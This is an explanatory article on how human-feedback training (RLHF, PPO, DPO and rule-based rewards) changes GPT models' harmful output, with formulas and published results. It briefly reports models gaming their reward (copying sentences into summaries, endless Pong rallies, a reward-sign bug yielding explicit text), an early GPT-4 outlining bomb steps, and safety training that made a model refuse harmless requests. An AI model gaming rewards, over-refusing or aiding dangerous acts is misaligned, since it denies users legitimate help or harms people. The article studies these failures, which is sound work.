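# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in GPT models: its effects on harmful outputs and on consistency of choice

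## What is a GPT model before human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI uses it to turn its GPT models, which start out as predictors of text, into assistants that follow instructions and avoid harmful output. People compare answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. OpenAI then trains the GPT model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

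A base model is a GPT model that has only learned to predict text. Everything OpenAI does to the model afterwards, including training it with human feedback, is called post-training. Researchers need the base model as a starting point to measure how much harmful output human feedback removes and how it affects the model's consistency. In decision theory, a model is consistent if the probabilities it states obey the laws of probability and its choices fit a single utility function, which is a scale of how good each outcome is.

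### Next-token prediction

GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer. A transformer is a type of neural network, and pre-training is the long first stage in which the network learns to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

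$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes them, a little at a time, to lower the average loss over the training text:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

If a document contains the words "the kettle is boiling", and the model gives "boiling" a probability of 0.5 after reading "the kettle is", the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6. The document supplies the correct next word, so nobody has to mark the answer and the method can run on trillions of tokens.

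If "boiling" follows those three words 30% of the time, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of exactly 30%. Pre-training therefore moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies of words in documents, which match the facts of the world only some of the time.

To produce an answer, the system draws the next token from the GPT model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats.

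### What OpenAI has disclosed about the text

GPT-3 is the last GPT model for which OpenAI published the full mix of training text. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, started with 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text and kept 570 gigabytes, a little over 1%. They discarded pages that looked unlike a set of reference texts, removed near-duplicates, and added two collections of books, English Wikipedia and WebText2, an enlarged version of the web collection used to train GPT-2. They also sampled more often from sources they judged to be of higher quality. Filtered Common Crawl made up about 82% of the available tokens but 60% of the training examples, while training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

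OpenAI relied heavily on WebText to define quality in its training data. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), WebText held only pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, net upvotes), and OpenAI trained its Common Crawl filter on WebText, Wikipedia and books. A weak form of human approval thus shaped the base model before anyone rated its answers. But Reddit users were approving a link, and a popular link can lead to a false or hateful page. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) cites an exploratory analysis by Luccioni and Viviano that found hate speech and adult content in Common Crawl. A filter that selects pages resembling well-regarded ones will let some of that through.

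OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier GPT models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names two sources of training data, publicly available data and data licensed from third parties. It withholds the model's size, the computing power used, how the dataset was built and the training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an openly documented text collection, gathers the few other available details: most of GPT-4's text was in English and dated from before September 2021, and OpenAI used word lists and classifiers to remove documents that broke its usage policies, including erotic content.

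GPT-3's filter selected text for quality, while GPT-4's also removed some kinds of content. This complicates comparisons between generations, because a base model trained on less of that content may produce less of it even before RLHF, so RLHF may not account for all of the improvement.

OpenAI listed GPT-5's training data as public data, data from partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. It repeated the list almost word for word for GPT-5.6. OpenAI had used the same sentence for the earlier models o3 and o4-mini, and the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave it a score of 0 for disclosing how the company acquires its data. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the first GPT-6 model, drops the list and mentions "diverse datasets" and a filtering pipeline.

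European law has drawn out more, since the EU's AI Act obliges developers to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI had already published one for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens, over twenty times what the company assembled for GPT-3, alongside more than a billion images. Common Crawl is the only public dataset with a name. The rest appears as categories:

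- pages that OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot, collected
- non-public material from third parties
- conversations with products such as ChatGPT, subject to users' privacy settings
- examples of professional work that OpenAI and its vendors created
- synthetic data, some of it from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI reports filtering its training data for quality, duplicates, safety, personal information and illegal content. It is less clear about licensing. Asked whether it has commercial licences from rights holders, it answered "Other" rather than yes or no, and described broad partnerships that may include access to archives. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* adds that the data may include copyrighted works and personal information.

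OpenAI still does not disclose the proportions of the training mix, the names of the private datasets, or the stage of training at which it introduced each kind of text. The stage matters most for the study of RLHF because GPT-5.6 was itself post-trained. If OpenAI used GPT-5.6's output in the first stage of GPT-6's training, then the GPT-6 base model had learned to imitate an assistant before its own human feedback began. In the system card, OpenAI also credits some of the new model's better behaviour to the composition of its pre-training data. The distinction between base model and post-training was clear for GPT-3 but has probably become less clear since.

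### What a base model does with a question

An invented prompt might read, "Why are the people who moved in next door so rude?" A helpful reply might suggest knocking on their door and saying hello. But in many documents, a line like this isn't followed by a helpful reply. On the index page of an advice site, the next lines would be more questions, such as "Can I complain to my landlord about noise?" On an angry forum, the next lines might blame the neighbours' nationality and insult everyone who shares it.

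A base model assigns a probability to each of these continuations, based on how well it fits the prompt and the text the model learned from, and then samples one. If it samples the insults, they will be fluent, because training improved its prediction of insults in the same way as its prediction of any other text. The loss has no term for the person who typed the question or for whether the reply helped them.

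Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports a similar case from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. If a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then another about the big bang. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call the prediction objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

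Replies like these make a base model look less capable than it is. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Given only the passage, GPT-3 got 76.2% right. Its errors were partly due to the prompt, which didn't show that the answer should be a single word, so the model gave some probability to longer continuations that were also good English. When the researchers put solved fill-in-the-blank examples before the passage, the score rose to 86.4% with the same parameters. The examples made the prompt resemble a document that would naturally continue with the correct answer.

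OpenAI directly compared GPT-4's base model with the RLHF model on multiple-choice exam questions and found that they did equally well on average. It concluded that the model's ability at exams came mainly from pre-training. Outsiders have had little chance to extend the comparison, because OpenAI gave access to the base model only selectively, for research.

Post-training does not have to teach the model most of what it can do. InstructGPT was GPT-3 trained further with human feedback, and it was OpenAI's first use of the method in a product. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the model, put this training at under 2% of the computing power and data used in pre-training. It described the process as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with a prompt. The 2% figure does not cover later models that are trained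 at length to reason.

### What the further training is meant to reduce

OpenAI wanted its post-training to make four kinds of output rarer:

- unhelpful answers, such as a question in reply to a question, or text that ignores the instruction
- fabrication, in which the model makes up facts and presents them as true
- toxic or discriminatory text, such as the sexist, racist and Islamophobic passages that Kahn describes in GPT-3's output
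- assistance with dangerous acts, such as directions for making a weapon

The first three were the stated motive for InstructGPT. The fourth became more pressing because of the training itself. A model that reliably follows instructions will also follow harmful ones, and in 2022 OpenAI warned that InstructGPT might be easier to misuse than GPT-3 for that reason. The remedy was a model that refuses certain requests, and the company called doing this reliably an open research problem. By the time of GPT-4 it had become a central part of the work. OpenAI printed the response of an early version of GPT-4 to a question about how to create a bomb, which began with a general overview of the steps, beside the refusal that a later version gave. (The early version was probably not a pure base model, since in another example it introduced itself as an AI model developed by OpenAI.)

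"Harmful output" has no single definition across this research. It may mean text that is toxic, dangerous, discriminatory or deceptive, depending on the test, so a model can improve on one test without improving on another.

In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues adopted these three terms for InstructGPT. They took helpful to mean that the model should help users solve their task, honest to mean that it should not fabricate information or mislead, and harmless to mean that it should cause no physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. The bomb question shows how helpfulness can conflict with harmlessness, and the three terms do not specify which should take priority. OpenAI has since moved to longer written rules. For GPT-6 Astra, it refers to detailed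 safety policies and to its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave.

### The models in order of release

| Date | Model | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Base model |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Base model with 175 billion parameters |
| January 2022 | InstructGPT | GPT-3 after RLHF |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Chat service, at first on a GPT-3.5 model |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Accepts images as well as text |
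| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Handles text, images and audio in one model |
| September 2024 | o1 | First of the reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Family that includes reasoning models |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | New model, and not a fine-tune of an earlier one |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Newest release |

OpenAI now releases models far more often than it did at the start. GPT-3 came a year after GPT-2 (Zong and Krishnamachari, 2022, *A Survey on GPT-3*), and GPT-6 came just over a year after GPT-5 (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*), but there are now smaller releases in between. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on September 22, 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later, GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17 (for the GPT-6.2 release, see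 Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work.

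## How does human feedback change the model?

OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three stages. First, labellers wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, labellers ranked other answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Researchers call the language model the policy during this last stage because they treat it as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability.

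Ouyang and colleagues published the size of each dataset and the main settings of each stage, details that OpenAI withheld for GPT-4.

### Earlier work on robots and summaries

The method comes from research on simulated robots and video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or define. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, and the robot's controller learned to earn a high reward from that model. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do backflips. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than scores because people made comparisons more consistently.

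*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) applied the idea to GPT-2. Labellers read a passage from a book and chose the best of four continuations. After the model was trained on 5,000 of these choices, labellers preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerfulness and 86% when it was vivid description. Training on summaries went less well, and after 60,000 choices the model had learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the source. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. Labellers preferred the copied summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers concluded that the labellers had not been judging quality in the intended sense.

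In the same project, a change to the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever labellers liked least. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the text stayed fluent. Because the labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only after training had finished. They later suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a run.

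Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to summaries and supervised their labellers more closely. They gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and labellers came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time. They used 64,832 comparisons to train models in the style of GPT-3. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Part of this advantage arose because the trained models wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length cut the preference for their summaries over the human-written ones by about 5 percentage points.

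### Labellers, instructions and prompts

Summarising is a narrow task, but for InstructGPT, OpenAI needed people who could judge answers to almost any request, including offensive ones. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. To screen candidates, OpenAI checked whether they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, graded the answers they wrote to delicate prompts, and asked which groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech about. Of the 19 labellers who later answered an anonymous survey, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three-quarters were under 35.

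When two labellers compared the same answers, they agreed about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI sent most comparisons to only one labeller, so the reward model's training data usually didn't show whether a second person would have disagreed.

OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness while it was collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases for the final evaluation. It left refusal training for later work. A labeller who followed the training instructions could rank a competent answer to a dangerous request above a refusal, and the reward model would then learn to score such answers highly.

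Most of the prompts came from customers who tried early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Labellers had to write the prompts used to train those early versions, because users of plain GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from each customer and removed personal information from those used for training. About 46% of the customer prompts asked for open-ended writing, such as a story or an advertisement, 12% were general questions, and 11% asked for ideas. Over 96% of the dataset was in English.

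| Stage | Training prompts | Source of prompts | What labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 from labellers, 1,430 from customers | One example answer per prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 from labellers, 26,584 from customers | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers per prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | All from customers | Nothing |

### Learning from example answers

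Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, but on text that labellers wrote in reply to prompts. This makes the model more likely to produce the words a labeller would use. OpenAI did this with GPT-3 models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

The models trained on the example answers 16 times. After the first pass, they stopped getting better at predicting new example answers, which is normally a signal to stop training. OpenAI continued because further passes still raised both the reward model's scores and the labellers' ratings. The answers were improving without closer imitation of the examples. An imitation loss penalises the model for choosing a different but equally good word, and it gives the model no information about bad answers, since every example is one to copy.

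### Rankings and the reward model

A ranking provides information about worse answers as well as better ones. Labellers saw between four and nine answers to each prompt, rated each answer from 1 to 7, and put them in order. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36, so a day of ranking produces far more comparisons than a day of judging single pairs.

OpenAI built the reward model from a GPT-3 model by replacing the last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number for a prompt and an answer. It used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable and would take much more compute.

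To turn numbers into predictions about people, the method uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other. As with Elo points, only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change any prediction. OpenAI fixed the scale by setting the average reward of the labellers' example answers to zero. The formula assumes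 that a single number per answer can account for people's preferences, which matters later for consistency.

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters θ to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a prompt x with K ranked answers, where a labeller preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\ln\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

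𝔼 is an average over the data, and the fraction in front keeps a prompt with many pairs from counting more than a prompt with few. If the preferred answer's reward is higher by 1, the loss on that pair is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rejected answer's reward is higher by 1, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two rewards towards the right order.

OpenAI tested the reward models by dividing the labellers into five groups, training on the rankings of four and predicting the choices of the fifth. The models predicted the held-out group's preferences 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers whose rankings they had been trained on. Labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so the models predicted a labeller's choices almost as well as another labeller could, though they were wrong on more than a quarter of pairs.

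### Reinforcement learning with PPO

The last stage needs no labellers. The policy starts from a version of GPT-3 that has already learned from the example answers, and it practises on customer prompts while the reward model stands in for a human judge. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. One round works as follows:

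1. The policy writes answers to a batch of 512 prompts, sampling each token from its own probabilities.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer.
3. A further network, the value function, estimates the score to expect at each point in the answer. The amount by which the actual result beats the estimate is the advantage.
4. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one.

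A large step based on one batch could ruin the model, so PPO limits the size of the change. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer, and let A be the advantage. With OpenAI's setting of 0.2 for the limit, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of the range. Once a good token has become 20% more likely, pushing it further in the same round earns nothing. OpenAI ran about 256,000 answers through this process, or roughly 500 rounds, so the policy met each prompt about eight times.

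PPO's limit applies to a single round, and many small steps can still carry the policy a long way. The full objective therefore contains two further terms that tie it to earlier models:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathrm{pretrain}}\big[\ln\pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

Here π_φ(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y after prompt x, and π_SFT is the same probability under the model the policy started from. The first term is the reward. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The third term rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pre-training text. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

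At β = 0.02, the penalty for making an answer ten times as likely is only 0.02 × ln 10, or about 0.05 points of reward. But the penalty adds up over the many tokens in an answer. If the policy doubles the probability of every token in a 100-token answer, the penalty is about 1.4 points, the same as the reward gap between two answers when labellers prefer one of them 80% of the time.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to stop it from drifting to text unlike the reward model's training data, where the scores may mean little. Such drift occurred in the 2017 experiments. When the reward model for the video game Pong was trained only on clips of early play, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. For InstructGPT, labellers gave poor ratings to policies trained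 with β at 0 or 2. The best results came at 0.01 to 0.02.

### How labellers judged the result

In OpenAI's main test, labellers compared answers to prompts from customers whose prompts it had not used in training. The labellers preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because GPT-3 treats a bare instruction as text to continue. To give GPT-3 a better chance, two of the researchers held a competition to write the best introductory examples to place before each prompt. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given the winning examples.

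Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On these prompts, a small amount of human data improved answers more than a hundredfold increase in size. This comparison measures only labellers' preferences, and the smaller model did not match the larger one in knowledge. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, the small InstructGPT scored 55% and the large GPT-3 scored 78%.

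These figures combine the effects of the example answers and the rankings. To separate them, OpenAI compared InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, and labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the reward model therefore added a large improvement beyond imitation, at least in the labellers' judgement.

The test favoured InstructGPT in some ways. Customers had written the prompts for early versions of it, and the judges included the people whose rankings had trained it. When OpenAI used prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 instead, the results changed little. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But this group came from the same two suppliers, so the check shows agreement only among similar contractors rather than the public at large.

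InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs, more often than GPT-3. It also made up facts less often and, when prompted to be respectful, wrote less toxic text. Some of what it learned carried over to requests that were rare in training. When asked in French to write a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more instructions for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story. OpenAI selected this example as an illustration and did not measure the effect.

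The rankings had unintended effects. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the outcome could not be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the density of the ball. OpenAI had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

### The loss on standard tests

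Reinforcement learning made the model worse at some tasks that GPT-3 had done well. OpenAI called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability that comes with making a model behave as people want. To counter this, OpenAI used the third term of the objective, which mixes eight passages from GPT-3's pre-training data into the reinforcement learning for every answer the policy writes.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included solved examples. SQuAD and DROP are reading tests, scored by how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the correct answer. The translation score, BLEU, measures overlap with a human translation. Higher scores are better in every row.

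| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO without pre-training text | InstructGPT (PPO with pre-training text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The remedy recovered all of the loss on SQuAD and most of it on DROP and translation, and it raised the model's HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It hardly affected how often labellers preferred the model's answers. The recovery was weaker without solved examples in the prompt, where GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT scored 15.2. Reinforcement learning probably isn't the main cause of that drop, because the SFT model had already fallen to 15.8. Scores on some other tests improved. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if a conclusion follows from a passage, the score with solved examples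 rose from 61% for GPT-3 to 77% for InstructGPT.

OpenAI also tested a stronger KL penalty in place of the pre-training text, since the penalty also holds the policy close to an earlier model. The test used the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with GPT-3 itself as the earlier model. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the usual value, the scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customer prompts, few of which resemble a reading test, while the pre-training text covers a much wider range of material.

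Some of the drop in performance returned with more reinforcement learning. When OpenAI trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for twice as long, with pre-training text included, its scores on the two reading tests fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

### The best policy in the ideal case

The objective also has an exact solution, which makes clear what kind of change the reward and the KL penalty ask for. Suppose that the policy can take on any probabilities at all, that training finds the best ones, and that there is no pre-training term. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting probability of answer y, π(y) its new probability and r(y) its reward. The quantity to maximise is

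$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Now define a new set of probabilities by multiplying each starting probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for the reward in J leaves

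$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. J is therefore highest when π = π*.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model gives the safe answer a probability of 10% and the harmful one 90%, and the safe answer's reward is higher by 2. The formula multiplies the safe answer's starting odds of 1 to 9 by exp(2/β). With β = 1, the factor is about 7.4, the odds become about 0.82 to 1, and the safe answer's probability rises to about 45%. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 55 and the probability rises to about 86%. The harmful answer is still possible in both cases, with probabilities of about 55% and 14%.

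In the ideal case, RLHF only reweights the answers that the model could already give. The factor exp(r/β) is never zero, so an answer that was possible before training stays possible after it. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Two answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, so the base model's tendencies persist wherever labellers are indifferent.

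The reweighting can also make harmful answers more likely. If labellers who put helpfulness first gave the harmful answer the reward lead of 2, its probability would rise from 90% to about 98.5% at β = 1.

The formula predicts the direction of change well but not its size, because real training stops well short of the optimum. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a reward gap of 2 would multiply the odds in favor of the harmless answer by exp(100), and the harmful answer would in practice never appear. Yet InstructGPT still produced toxic and violent text, sometimes unprompted. The reward model can score a harmful answer too highly, and a few hundred rounds of PPO move the probabilities only part of the way to the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues measured how far training falls short on a small GPT-2 model, using an automatic sentiment score as the reward so that they could estimate the optimum. After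 2 million practice answers, the policy was still clearly short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap.

Both large and small values of β have drawbacks. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, treats RLHF as a decision to build one set of priorities into the model. A large β leaves the model close to where it started. A small β concentrates its probability on the answers that score best under the priorities used in training. If users or regulators later want different priorities, the answers they would choose may have become very rare. Gans proves that, when the two sets of priorities favour different answers and β is small enough, it is better to leave the starting model alone and pick the best of its answers afterwards. Priorities can differ in this way in practice, as InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers by one order of priorities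 and evaluated them by another. However, the proof assumes that someone can look through all the possible answers and recognise the best. Generating and scoring many answers to every request is slow and expensive, and training the preference into the model makes this unnecessary.

### Direct preference optimisation

The same formula leads to a simpler way of training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the rearranged version above, which expresses an answer's reward through the amount by which the best policy has raised its probability. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards, and the term β ln Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and the starting model but no reward model:

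$$L(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) lowers this loss on a fixed set of human comparisons. It raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with the largest changes where the policy ranks a pair wrongly. The policy doesn't have to write new answers during training, which is why *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the method to supervised learning. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. When people compared the two methods, they preferred DPO 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest InstructGPT, and did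 not settle how well DPO works on prompts unlike those in its data. Because DPO targets the same optimum as RLHF with a KL penalty, it also reweights the starting model's answers without removing any.

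## How did OpenAI's method change after InstructGPT?

InstructGPT's reward came from a model trained to predict labellers' preferences. Since then, OpenAI has added rewards based on written rules, which a language model applies to each answer. People still write the rules, but in safety training they judge far fewer of the answers.

### GPT-4's rule-based reward models

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was still brittle after RLHF and sometimes behaved in undesired ways on prompts where the instructions to labellers had been vague. Labellers without a clear rule have to guess, and the reward model is trained on their guesses.

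As a remedy, OpenAI used GPT-4 itself as a rule-based reward model, without any special training for the task. GPT-4 classified each answer from the policy using a rubric written by people, and this classification determined an extra reward during PPO. The policy earned the reward for refusing prompts known to ask for harmful content, such as advice on committing a crime, and for not refusing prompts known to be safe. OpenAI sorted the prompts with GPT-4, human reviewers and its Moderation API, a tool that detects harmful text.

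The extra reward could conflict with the ordinary one, because labellers might have favoured helpful answers to requests that should be refused under the rubric. OpenAI rewrote some of the conflicting comparison data and gave the classifier enough weight to override the reward model when it scored unwanted answers highly.

OpenAI did not publish a comparison of GPT-4 with and without the classifier, so its separate effect is unknown. In 2024, OpenAI researchers tested a more detailed version of the idea against human safety data.

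### Rule-Based Rewards

Human data on safety is expensive to correct, because fixing a labelling habit often means relabelling the data or collecting more. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes labellers who, when ranking answers to requests about self-harm, favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help someone in another country.

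Their method takes a policy for handling unsafe requests and breaks it into propositions, which are simple statements about an answer. Examples are "contains a short apology", "refuses" and "uses judgemental language". Language models check single statements like these more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy. A grader model reads the prompt p and the answer c, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a number φ for each proposition. The total reward is

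$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\text{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

R_rm comes from an ordinary reward model, fitted to comparisons in which people judged only helpfulness. Each weight w sets how much one proposition counts. To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of known quality to each prompt. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be one good refusal, two clumsy ones and one answer with the forbidden content. For every pair in which answer a should beat answer b, they minimised

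$$\max\big(0,\;1+R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b)-R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

This loss falls to zero once the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. If the helpfulness model gives 2 points to bomb-making instructions and 0.5 to a polite refusal, the loss is 2.5. Adding a weight of 2 for "refuses" and −1 for "complies", with a grader that is certain about both, lowers the instructions to 1 point and raises the refusal to 2.5, so the loss is zero.

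Each type of request has only about 20 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's prompts. But the method needs a capable grader. On those answers, the largest grader averaged 94% accuracy and the smallest averaged 44%.

The main experiment compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. One learned only from comparisons of helpfulness, another also learned from safety comparisons by experienced annotators, and the third used the rules in place of those safety comparisons. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which version had written them.

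| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

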